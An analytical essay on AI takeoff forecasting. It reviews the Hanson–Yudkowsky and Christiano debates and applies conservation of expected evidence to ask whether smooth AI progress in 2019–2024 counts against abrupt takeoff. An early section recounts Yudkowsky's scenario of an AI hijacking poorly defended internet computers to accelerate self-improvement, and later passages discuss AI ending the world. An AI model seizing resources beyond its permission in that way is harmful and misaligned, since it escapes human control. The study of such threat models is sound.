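# Would early AI jumps have counted as evidence for abrupt takeoff? A symmetry test for updating on smooth progress

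## The takeoff dispute and the charge of one-sided updating

In artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, "takeoff" means the transition from advanced AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Nobody has observed a takeoff, and forecasters disagree about what one would look like. Some expect an abrupt takeoff (also called fast takeoff, hard takeoff or "foom"), in which AI goes from limited to world-dominating capability within days to months, and no intermediate system has a comparable effect on the world. Others expect a gradual takeoff (also called slow or soft takeoff), in which capability and impact rise continuously, so that somewhat weaker systems have already changed the world by the time very powerful ones arrive.

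AI improved a great deal between 2019 and 2024, and many observers describe the improvement as smooth. This has led critics to accuse people who expect abrupt takeoff of one-sided updating. The critics argue that these people would have cited sudden leaps during those years as support, so they cannot treat the absence of leaps as irrelevant. Whether the charge holds depends on what the abrupt and gradual views of takeoff each claim, and on some elementary probability.

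### Two pictures of takeoff

The best-known early clash was on a blog in late 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts. Yudkowsky argued for abrupt takeoff, and his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) offers a concrete story. A moderately capable AI runs on a thousand processors. It can improve its own code, but so slowly that, by its own estimate, the changes it already has in mind will take another fifty years. From outside it looks stalled. The AI then examines the code of operating systems and routers, which takes a lot of low-grade reasoning and perhaps no genius, and seizes the poorly defended computers on the internet. If ten thousand times as much computing power makes it only ten times better at improving itself, the fifty years still shrink to five, and every improvement now helps to produce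 the next.

Yudkowsky compares this to a pile of uranium. Adding more uranium can make a reaction that used to die out sustain itself, even though each neutron behaves as it did before. In AI, the critical threshold would be a level of capability at which progress begins to feed on itself or to generalise very widely. A bond is a simple example of the feedback. A constant investment yields returns that grow linearly, y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. If the returns are reinvested, they obey dy/dt = my and grow exponentially, y = e^(mt). When an AI's improvements go back into its own ability to improve, Yudkowsky expects the process either to die out or to accelerate rapidly, because a steady climb at a human pace would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that m can take any value and that the equation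 doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. That seems right about the equation, but Yudkowsky's case rests more on his expectation that thresholds, windfalls of computing power and new insights would amplify one another, and he declined to quantify the trajectory.

Writers on takeoff use words like "fast" and "slow" differently. The research group AI Impacts reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Yudkowsky usually had short periods in mind, but in *What I think if not why* (2008) he allows that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. His view depends more on the lack of warning from comparable earlier systems than on the exact duration.

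Hanson expected something closer to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. As Alexander (2022) summarizes his position in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, many people improve many technologies over decades, each invention makes others possible (gears, then steam engines, then railways), and the change happens at no single moment. Hanson rejected a local scenario. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's sketch of it, in which one small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in software architecture and pulls away from everybody else. Hanson could not see how one project would out-innovate the rest of the world.

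He pictured AI beginning as uploaded human brains, which now looks less likely because of progress in machine learning. Alexander treats the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the later leading advocate of gradualism. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at research to arrive before AI that is excellent at it, and to speed up laboratories and businesses in the meantime. World output, which now doubles roughly every 25 years, would double in four years before it ever doubled in one. By the time anyone built an overwhelmingly powerful system, the world would already be strange, and the builders would have competitors with systems nearly as good.

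Alexander notes that a gradual takeoff would let people test systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board as the danger becomes visible. In an abrupt takeoff, people would need to have the theory for making an AI safe ready beforehand, because they would have no chance to learn from trial and error.

### What the two sides disagree about

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues for the gradual view by claiming that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, because the worse one is easier to build. He also claims that the slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much.

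Yudkowsky answered three years later, in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He more or less grants the first claim and rejects the second. He argues that a precursor can contain nearly all the ideas and still have almost none of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. His favourite case is the chimpanzee, which by his reckoning has at least 95% of the human "brain tech" and nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the environment.

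Christiano thinks the chimpanzee comparison is the best argument for abrupt takeoff, but still a weak one. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain in abilities that had never been selected for. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and will pick up easy gains in usefulness as they go. Yudkowsky replies that brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. He thinks this shows that there is a possible design where a small modification greatly increases generality, whatever the designer was aiming at. The crux is whether AI developers will reach such a design before or after less general systems have transformed the economy.

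### Christiano's output-doubling test

Christiano proposed counting takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, takeoff is abrupt.

A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano himself, uses a simple model to work out how fast AI can grow while takeoff still counts as gradual under the test. In the model, AI output just adds to human output. Suppose human output is 1 unit and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of a unit, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output pushes this past a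 full doubling, so takeoff is gradual by the test. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and it takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. In the four years before it, the total grew by only about an eighth plus ordinary growth, so takeoff is abrupt. The dividing line in this model is near a tripling each year, so a "slow" takeoff can be very fast by everyday standards.

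Yudkowsky dislikes the framing but accepts that the test separates the two views. He mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until the world suddenly ends, so if an AI's conversion of the solar system counts as output, he is happy to say that no four-year doubling will precede it. He also objects to Christiano's remark that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. The impact may come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but he thinks it comes later relative to today.

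Output also lags behind what AI can do. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that AI will end the world while ordinary buyers still can't get a self-driving car, because regulators have to approve the cars first. If powerful systems wait a few years for approval, capability might climb steadily and takeoff would still count as abrupt on Christiano's test. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, avoids some of this problem by measuring the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

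Neither camp is certain. Alexander puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one third, and the probability given in the comment just described moves from 30% to between 40% and 50% on the doubling test. So the dispute is partly over how much probability each view deserves, and the charge of one-sided updating is about how those probabilities should change.

### Credence, odds and likelihood ratios

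A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Suppose your credence that there are mice in your kitchen is 20%. That leaves 80% against, so the odds of mice are 1 to 4. You wipe the counter and check it again in the morning. You have a 30% chance of finding droppings if there are mice, and a 1% chance of finding something you would mistake for droppings if there are none.

You update by multiplying your odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Droppings have a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.01, or 30 in favour of mice, so the odds go from 1:4 to 30:4 and your credence rises from 20% to about 88%. A clean counter has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, so your credence falls from 20% to about 15%.

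Droppings would have been evidence of mice, so the clean counter must be evidence against them. It is much weaker evidence, because even a kitchen with mice usually has a clean counter in the morning. If each morning were an independent test, ten clean mornings in a row would bring the probability of mice below 1%. But if the mice live behind the wall and never go near the counter, the mornings are not independent, and you may learn little more from ten than from one.

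### The symmetry argument

The charge against believers in abrupt takeoff has the same structure, with jumps in place of droppings. A jump is an advance far above the earlier trend on a stated measure. Smooth progress stays close to that trend, though it can still be fast.

A thought experiment of Alexander's shows why the words "on a stated measure" matter. In it, an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. On a graph, the logarithm of IQ is a straight line throughout, while the effect on society is flat and then vertical.

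With those terms in hand, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If AI progress in 2019–2024 had come in jumps, people who expect abrupt takeoff would have cited the jumps as evidence for it.
2. Citing them would have been warranted, because jumps in those years were more probable if takeoff will be abrupt than if it will be gradual.
3. No such jumps came, and progress in those years was smooth.
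4. So smooth progress in those years must lower credence in abrupt takeoff.

The symmetry test is to ask whether the opposite observation would have supported the hypothesis. If it would have, the actual observation must count against the hypothesis. This follows from the same arithmetic as the clean counter example. The general form is a theorem called conservation of expected evidence, according to which today's credence equals the probability-weighted average of the credences one might hold after looking.

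Each part of the argument has its own way of failing:

- **Premise 1** is false if believers in abrupt takeoff would have shrugged at jumps, and their reaction to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, is one of the few pieces of evidence on that.
- **Premise 2** is false if jumps in those years were equally probable on both views, as they would be if progress below the critical threshold carried no information about what happens at it.
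- **Premise 3** is false if the record of 2019–2024 contains real jumps on a measure that bears on takeoff.
- **The conclusion** does not follow if "jump" changes its meaning on the way, say from a leap in AI's effect on the world in premise 2 to a leap in benchmark scores in premise 3.

Premise 1 is a claim about people, and the conclusion does not strictly need it. If premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false, believers in abrupt takeoff would have been wrong to treat jumps as evidence for it, but smooth progress does not change its probability. If premise 1 is false but the other two premises hold, nobody has applied a double standard, yet credence in abrupt takeoff should still fall. The premises do not determine how far it should fall, and someone who accepts all of them could still think that six years of smooth progress are only weak evidence against abrupt takeoff.

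## What conservation of expected evidence requires

The theorem behind the symmetry test has a two-line proof, and its best-known popular statement comes from Yudkowsky, a leading believer in abrupt takeoff. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky 2007) gave the theorem that name more than a year before his blog debate with Hanson. It opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 wrote a bitter account of their trials. In Spee's account, an evil life was taken as proof of guilt, but so was a good life, because witches try hard to appear virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison were also treated as signs of guilt.

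Anyone who followed a single trial heard only half of this reasoning, and that half could sound fair on its own. Spee heard both halves because he heard many confessions. People arguing about AI takeoff can't compare both halves, because 2019–2024 happened only once and nobody can hear what believers in abrupt takeoff would have said if those years had gone differently. But probability theory restricts which pairs of reactions one person can consistently have.

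### The theorem and its proof

Let H be a hypothesis, E a possible observation, and ¬E the case where E does not happen. P(H) is your credence in H today, and P(H | E) is your credence in H on the supposition that E happens. H can be true along with E or true without it, so:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and ¬E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | ¬E) × P(¬E)

The second line only applies the definition of conditional probability to each term of the first. Its right-hand side is the probability-weighted average of the two credences you might hold after looking, so today's credence equals the credence you should expect, on average, to have tomorrow. LessWrong's reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes this as a case of the law of total expectation, also called the law of iterated expectations.

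The symmetry test uses a corollary. Since P(E) and P(¬E) add up to 1, you can subtract P(H) from both sides and get a form that a reader posted in an early comment on Yudkowsky's essay:

0 = [P(H | E) − P(H)] × P(E) + [P(H | ¬E) − P(H)] × P(¬E)

Suppose E would raise your credence in H, and you are not certain whether E will happen. The first bracket is then positive, and so is the first product. Since the two products sum to zero, the second must be negative, so ¬E would lower your credence. If E would not change your credence, ¬E would not change it either.

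Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from philosophy, is closely related to the theorem. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, imagines a weather forecaster who says on the evening news that there is a 50% chance of rain. He has a manual for revising the forecast overnight, and someone who studies it discovers that every possible set of overnight data would bring the morning forecast below 20%. Even someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather can see that something is wrong with the evening forecast. Van Fraassen's general principle is that your current opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to have about it. For people with precise probabilities, he derives a stricter version, in which the current probability equals the expected value of the future one.

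Conservation of expected evidence relates credences you have now, some of them conditional on things you haven't yet observed, whereas Reflection relates your credence now to what you will actually believe later. People sometimes foresee that they will believe things for bad reasons. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would convince him that steering for the rocks was a good idea, but this gave him no reason to think so beforehand. Van Fraassen replies that a belief formed while someone has lost control of his judgment doesn't count as his opinion in the relevant sense, and that a person still in control should commit himself to changing his mind only in ways he can endorse.

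### How far each outcome moves credence

The corollary fixes the direction of each update and leaves the size open. To see how the sizes work, suppose your credence in abrupt takeoff is 0.5. You think the chance of a jump in a given year is 0.30 if takeoff will be abrupt and 0.10 if it will be gradual. (I.e. jumps are fairly unusual either way. The numbers are only for illustration, and the probabilities that forecasters have really stated are another matter.)

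The overall chance of a jump is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. If a jump comes, your credence in abrupt takeoff should rise to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. If none comes, it should fall to 0.35/0.80 = 0.4375. The weighted average is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.4375 = 0.5, which equals your prior credence.

So a jump would raise your credence by 0.25, while a year without one lowers it by only 0.0625. The rise is four times the fall because a year without a jump is four times as probable as a year with one. Someone who would update a lot on a jump but updates only a little on its absence may be doing what the theorem requires.

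It also follows that you can often predict which way your credence will move. In the example, there is an 80% chance that a year from now you will be less confident in abrupt takeoff than you are today. The AI Alignment Forum's reference page on the theorem is mistaken, if taken literally, in advising people who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to update now. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2019) explains why, using the example of a universal law that you are nearly sure of. Each day without a counterexample should make you slightly surer, and you expect nearly every day to be like that. This doesn't justify becoming surer in advance, because a counterexample would destroy your belief entirely, and that small chance balances all the likely small gains, so the average change you should expect is zero.

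Yudkowsky himself has relied on predictable updates in the related dispute about when advanced AI will arrive. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) discusses his remark that people should be able to work out which way they would update if they knew some specifics instead of none. The theorem allows almost every specific fact to move a credence in the same direction, but not all of them. If 95% of the facts you might learn would raise a credence by 0.01, the other 5% must lower it by 0.19 on average. If you can't think of any facts that would lower it, your credence is already too low.

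The absence of a jump is weaker evidence still if jumps are rare on both views. Suppose the yearly chance of a jump is 0.03 on the abrupt view and 0.01 on the other. A jump would still triple the odds of abrupt takeoff and raise your credence from 0.5 to 0.75, but a year without one would only lower it to about 0.495. In a companion essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), Yudkowsky makes the general point with gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that a missing one is very weak evidence, at least when many others have been found. A believer in abrupt takeoff can use this to defend a small update, but only by accepting that a jump in any particular year was very unlikely even on his own view. He can't then also present jumps as something his view led people to expect.

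### Six years without a jump

Six jump-free years, like the mornings in the mouse example, count for more if they are independent. Suppose first that they are, so that once you know which kind of takeoff is coming, a jump in one year doesn't change the chance of a jump in the next. With the original chances of 0.30 and 0.10, each year without a jump multiplies the odds of abrupt takeoff by 0.70/0.90. Six such years multiply the odds by about 0.22, which lowers a credence of 0.5 to about 0.18.

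This is a large fall for six years without a jump. It happens because, if the years are independent, the abrupt view's 30% chance of a jump each year implies an 88% chance of at least one in six years. Someone who expects abrupt takeoff but never thought early jumps were that likely has no reason to accept the figure of 0.18.

At the other extreme, one underlying fact might determine the outcome in all six years. Perhaps the methods researchers were using either produce jumps every year or never produce them, and the probability that they produce jumps is 0.30 if takeoff will be abrupt and 0.10 if it will be gradual. The first year without a jump then lowers your credence to 0.4375, and it stays there because the next five years add no evidence.

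In an intermediate case, the methods are jump-prone with probability 0.6 if takeoff will be abrupt and 0.2 if it will be gradual. Jump-prone methods produce a jump in half of all years, and other methods never do. The chances of a jump in any single year are still 0.30 and 0.10, but six jump-free years now bring your credence in abrupt takeoff to 0.34, and no number of them could bring it below one third. This is because jump-free years can at most show that the methods aren't jump-prone, which had a probability of 0.4 on the abrupt view and 0.8 on the gradual view.

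Credence in abrupt takeoff, starting from 0.5, develops as follows in the three cases:

| Years without a jump | Independent years | Jump-prone methods that produce jumps in half of years | One fact settles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

So two people can agree on everything about a single year and still end up with credences of 0.18 and 0.44 after 2019–2024. We therefore need to ask both how likely a jump was on each person's view and what a quiet 2019 would have implied about 2020. Full independence seems to me the least plausible of the three, since many of the leading systems in those years were scaled-up versions of one family of methods.

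Assuming the years are independent, a jump in exactly one of the six would have lowered a credence of 0.5 in abrupt takeoff to 0.46. The jump would have tripled the odds, but the five quiet years would have more than offset it. Jumps in two of the years would have raised the credence to about 0.77. Someone who cites the one jump and ignores the five quiet years is being selective, even though the jump is evidence for abrupt takeoff.

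We also shouldn't expect a confident believer to change sides. If you start at 0.9 instead of 0.5, you end up at about 0.67 even if the years are independent. You still think abrupt takeoff is more likely than not, so a critic who only asks which side you are on will see no change.

### Smooth progress and the absence of a jump

The calculations so far have only two outcomes, a jump or no jump. In the popular version of the argument, people infer from "jumps would have supported abrupt takeoff" that "smooth progress counts against it". That goes further than the calculations, because without a jump AI could also have stalled, as it more or less did in some earlier decades.

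Suppose that you again start at 0.5 and that your expectations for some period are these:

| Outcome | Chance if abrupt | Chance if gradual | Credence in abrupt takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Smooth progress | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Stall | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

A jump supports abrupt takeoff, and smooth progress also supports it, very slightly. These updates are consistent with conservation of expected evidence, unlike those in Spee's witch trial, because the third outcome, a stall, counts against abrupt takeoff. The credences in the last column average to the prior of 0.5 when weighted by the outcomes' overall probabilities of 0.20, 0.475 and 0.325.

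If you learn only that there was no jump, your credence in abrupt takeoff falls to 0.4375, as before. That figure is a weighted average of your credence if progress was smooth and your credence if it stalled. If you then learn that progress was smooth, your credence rises above where it started, so in this example smooth progress is evidence for abrupt takeoff even though the absence of a jump, taken alone, is evidence against it. The theorem requires you to update on everything you learned, and people who watched AI from 2019 to 2024 learned more than that there was no jump.

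Someone might have expectations like those in the table if they think takeoff will be abrupt if useful discoveries are close together, and gradual if each one takes a lot of work. Stalls would then be more common in worlds heading for gradual takeoff. Steady progress would suggest that the discoveries are there to find, which could outweigh the weak evidence against abrupt takeoff from seeing no jump.

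To block this, the symmetry argument also needs the premise that smooth progress was less probable if takeoff will be abrupt than if it will be gradual. With three outcomes, this holds when moving from the gradual view to the abrupt view raises the probability of jumps by more than it lowers the probability of stalls. In the table, the probability of jumps rises by 0.20 and that of stalls falls by 0.25, so the premise narrowly fails. If both views made stalls equally likely, the premise would hold, because any probability the abrupt view added to jumps would have to come from smooth progress.

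The premise would be more secure if stalls were more probable on the abrupt view than on the gradual one. For example, if the chances of a jump, smooth progress and a stall were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 on the abrupt view and 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 on the gradual view, smooth progress would lower a credence of 0.5 in the abrupt view to 0.30. Yudkowsky's story of the AI that looks stalled from the outside until it takes over other computers gives some support for expecting stalls on the abrupt view. But his story is about a single system just below the critical threshold, and it may not show how the whole field should look years earlier. I think the premise is plausible for most versions of the two views, but it is a claim about AI that doesn't follow from the theorem, so critics of the abrupt view have to argue for it.

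Demski points out a similar mistake about what counts as the observation. The alternative to observing something is failing to observe it, which is different from observing the opposite. For example, he can check whether he is dreaming by looking around and considering the question seriously. When he is awake, he concludes that he is awake. When he is asleep, he almost never does the check, so he never reaches the answer "asleep". The test is still good because he only completes it when he is awake.

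In the takeoff dispute, a smooth graph is one that somebody chose to publish. If a determined gradualist could have found ten smooth benchmarks even in a world full of jumps, ten smooth graphs from him are very weak evidence that progress is smooth. The same applies to ten jumps from somebody who collects jumps. Demski advises keeping such evidence but accounting for how it was selected. You estimate how convincing a case this person would have made whether or not they were right, and then update on how far the actual case exceeds or falls short of that.

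### Citing a jump and being right to cite it

The theorem doesn't describe how people talk. Someone might cite a jump, for example, because they think it shows that advanced AI is nearer than most people suppose, which has little to do with the shape of takeoff.

Suppose someone updates on one side only. He starts with a credence of 0.5 in abrupt takeoff and thinks a jump has a 20% chance. If the jump comes, he will move to 0.75, and if it doesn't, he will stay at 0.5. His expected future credence is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.55, but the theorem requires it to equal his current credence of 0.5. Van Fraassen's range requirement doesn't rule this out, at least when we apply it only to this one credence, because 0.5 lies at the edge of the range from 0.5 to 0.75.

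The mistake can also be shown as a loss of money. Van Fraassen describes "double trades", in which a person sells something and later buys it back, at prices he considers fair each time. Suppose the one-sided updater sells a ticket that pays $1 if takeoff is abrupt. His fair price today is $0.50. If there is a jump, he will be willing to buy the ticket back for $0.75, losing $0.25. If there is no jump, he will buy it back for $0.50 and break even. He can lose money but can't gain any, even though he considers each trade fair when he makes it. By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped resting his case on such arguments, because they depend on a simple theory of decision that may not apply very widely, but he still thought them useful illustrations.

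The one-sided updater can restore consistency by continuing to treat a jump as evidence and accepting that its absence lowers his credence to 0.4375. Or he can grant that a jump would have been no evidence, because jumps before the critical threshold are equally probable on both views, and stay at 0.5 whether or not one occurs. He can also take a position in between. If he now thinks the chance of a jump was 0.22 on the abrupt view and 0.18 on the other, a jump would have raised his credence to 0.55 and its absence lowers it to 0.4875. Yudkowsky calls this a zero-sum game, in which you can weaken the counter-evidence only by giving up a matching amount of support.

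Consistency doesn't favour either repair. The right one depends on whether jumps were more probable on the abrupt view, and logic can't settle that. But what someone would have said about a jump is a clue to what his view predicted. If he had thought carefully about takeoff and would sincerely have taken a jump as support for the abrupt view, he probably didn't regard jumps as equally likely on both views, and the second repair would be a change of view. He may have good reasons for the change, but he should acknowledge that he is making it.

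When the question is about smooth progress, he can also use the defence from the three-outcome table, that a jump would have supported his view and smooth progress is neutral or slightly favourable. This defence requires him to accept that a stall would have counted against abrupt takeoff. If he would have explained a stall away too, for example by saying that AI always looks quiet before the threshold, he is back in the position of the witch's judges.

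### Camps and their members

So far this section has considered a single person, but critics often accuse a whole camp of inconsistency. They say that people who expect abrupt takeoff would have cited jumps as evidence but now dismiss smooth progress. A camp can look inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent.

Suppose Ann and Ben both start with a credence of 0.55 in abrupt takeoff. Ann thinks the chance of an early jump is 0.30 if takeoff will be abrupt and 0.10 if it will be gradual. Ben thinks it is 0.10 either way, because what happens below the threshold has nothing to do with what happens at it. If a jump comes, Ann moves to about 0.79 and writes a post about it, while Ben has no reason to write anything. If no jump comes, critics say that abrupt takeoff has become less likely, and Ben replies that years without a jump are no evidence. Someone who reads only Ann's post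 in the first case and Ben's reply in the second will think that believers in abrupt takeoff count jumps as evidence but dismiss their absence, even though Ann and Ben have each been consistent.

Updating also changes who belongs to the camp. After one year without a jump, Ann's credence in abrupt takeoff falls to about 0.49, so she now leans slightly towards gradual takeoff and has left the camp. A critic looking for believers in abrupt takeoff will find people like Ben, who never thought jumps were informative and so had no reason to update. If the critic compares what Ann said before 2019 with what Ben says in 2024, the camp will seem to have changed its standard of evidence, even though neither of them did. The same can happen among gradualists. If a jump had come, those who took jumps seriously as evidence would have been the most likely to leave, and most of those who remained would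 have thought it didn't matter.

A critic can still object that Ben's probabilities are wrong, but that is a dispute about AI. To show that someone has a double standard, a critic needs to show that the same person said jumps would count as evidence for abrupt takeoff and denied that smooth progress counts against it. Ideally, the person wrote the claim about jumps before anyone knew how AI would progress.

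## What each side predicted before 2020

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argue about takeoff for some 700 pages in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review that checks the book for predictions we can now test, describes the search for clear ones as painful. They are hard to find partly because the two men mostly argued about the final stage of AI development. "AI will go foom" is a claim about what happens at the critical threshold, and someone could believe it while expecting jumps, steady progress or little progress in 2019–2024.

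Premise 1 of the symmetry argument requires evidence from before 2020. It would be well supported if believers in abrupt takeoff had written then that they expected early jumps, or at least that early jumps would support their view.

### How to read the old texts

A passage's value as evidence of what each side predicted depends on four things: what event the author describes, whether that event comes before or after the critical threshold, whether the author's view makes a jump or smooth progress more likely, and how firmly the author commits to it. An explicit prediction deserves more weight than an implication, and a schematic drawing or an aside about evolution deserves less than either.

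Yudkowsky places the threshold at the start of self-improvement or wide generality, and Bostrom places it at roughly human level. AI in 2019–2024 was still below the threshold by either definition, so their passages about what happens after it don't help much in working out what they predicted for those years.

Yudkowsky's clearest statement about the years before the threshold is from 2021, when he said that growth would stay near 5% a year until the end. Two of the six years were already over by then, so the statement can't count as a prediction about those two.

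Many remarks in these texts suggest that Yudkowsky expected lumpy progress and Hanson expected smooth progress. The texts also include some passages where a gradualist expects bursts and some where a believer in abrupt takeoff expects calm, and these are at least as informative.

### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky's best-known argument is that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites the algorithms it thinks with, will either die out or accelerate out of control. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay comparing older and newer arguments about takeoff, quotes his 2008 version at length. In it, he offers a half-serious slogan saying that Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power) is exponential now, and that it would be odd if it stayed exponential once the improving computers were doing the research. He also writes, "Our present life is no good indicator of things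 to come." He assumes that the trend is smooth now and predicts that it will break later. He doesn't suggest in this passage that it should already look jagged.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the argument from self-improvement doesn't settle how progress will speed up. If a human-level AI could improve itself very quickly, progress has to speed up at some point between now and then, but it could do so gradually. To predict a sudden change, you also have to assume that useful self-improvement goes abruptly from impossible to possible. Christiano agrees that progress will probably have exploded by the time AI reaches human level, but he thinks the world will have changed a great deal before that. So someone can believe in explosive self-improvement without expecting an abrupt takeoff, let alone early jumps.

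The half of the argument about dying out does imply that an early AI, still below the threshold, should make a few improvements to itself and then stall. Hanson, though a gradualist, expected similar short bursts from human toolmakers. He opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve one another and plans to continue until it can take over most industries. He wrote that storms of mutual improvement do happen but "usually run out quickly", and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

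Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood since 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that it failed for lack of a few insights. He thought that even visiting the future to see modern software would not have made much difference. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team of AIs would be any more plausible.

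Yudkowsky replied that the feedback matters. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs, to Hanson's list of relevant factors. He thought that recursivity and the way early wins make later wins easier together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

This exchange is quite useful for the symmetry test. Hanson offered an undramatic episode as evidence against abrupt takeoff, and Yudkowsky declined to count it because the loop was too weak. He did so in 2008. So when believers in abrupt takeoff now reply that progress below the threshold tells us little, they are not making up an excuse for 2019–2024. (It may still be a bad reply.)

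### The last gear

Yudkowsky's other main argument came from the gap between chimpanzees and humans. In 2008 he wrote that it "lightly suggests a critical threshold", and he compared general intelligence to "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". Until then, an observer would presumably see a machine that does very little.

In his 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky notes that human brains are about four times as big as chimpanzee brains, but he thinks we can learn very little from this because most of the differences are almost certainly in the algorithms. So he expects changes that would be hard to see from outside to make a large difference in what a mind can do.

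AI Impacts made a further distinction when it collected arguments of this sort in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). It drew from human evolution the lesson that progress was discontinuous in the returns to intelligence, "if not in intelligence itself". If that is right, a psychologist who gave every generation of our ancestors the same puzzles might have seen scores rise smoothly right up to the point where they took over the planet. On this version of the abrupt view, one should expect smooth scores.

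### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Yudkowsky comes closest to predicting early jumps when he discusses insight. In 2008 he wrote that intelligence is about architecture (the basic design of a mind, as opposed to what it knows) and that "architecture is mostly about deep insights". In a 2011 in-person debate with Hanson, he estimated that about ten insights were missing, though he also said there might be only one or two important ones. If so few steps separate us from human-level AI, each must be large, and a field that advances by large steps should show jumps.

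How surprising six quiet years would be depends on how spread out the insights are. If the ten insights come at random times over thirty years, the chance that a given six-year stretch contains none is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so six quiet years would be surprising. If they come over a century instead, the chance is 0.94^10, or about 54%, and six quiet years are unremarkable. Yudkowsky would not choose between timetables like these. He summed up his view of when machine intelligence would arrive as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either."

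The calculation also assumes that every insight shows up on some graph when it arrives. But if intelligence is like the machine that needs its last gear, the first nine insights might barely change any graph. In that case, the author's two arguments imply different predictions for the early years, and it's unclear from the texts which one he would have followed.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he also expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" during an intelligence explosion. He found it hard to analyse a scenario in which an AI already runs on so much hardware that adding more is difficult, because he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms. Still, he could not rule out that a large agency would use huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. In 2008 he had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer of the time, or maybe even on one from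 1996.

Someone who believed this should have been surprised to see AI improve steadily as companies paid for more computation. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* makes this complaint, noting that the computation used in machine learning runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020 and was nearly always key to the better performance. The complaint seems fair, but it is about what drives progress, and someone could think that algorithms matter most and still expect them to improve in small steps. The remark about desktops bears more directly on takeoff itself. If the hardware is already more than sufficient when somebody finds the last insight, AI could make an enormous jump after years without one.

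Yudkowsky also doubted that machines would take over human work one job at a time. IBM's Deep Blue could beat people at chess using specialised methods, but he thought humanlike performance in biology research would probably take a whole mind, which could then learn many other jobs. On this view, early leaps in narrow domains are possible but wouldn't necessarily be steps towards general ability.

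Hanson's position is easier to classify. He argued that most tools need a few key insights and "thousands of small insights", and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved only small credit for recent successes. These claims cover the years before any threshold and point fairly firmly to smooth progress. But he also thought insights were probably distributed roughly as a power law, with many of small scope and a few of large scope, so an occasional jump would not have refuted him.

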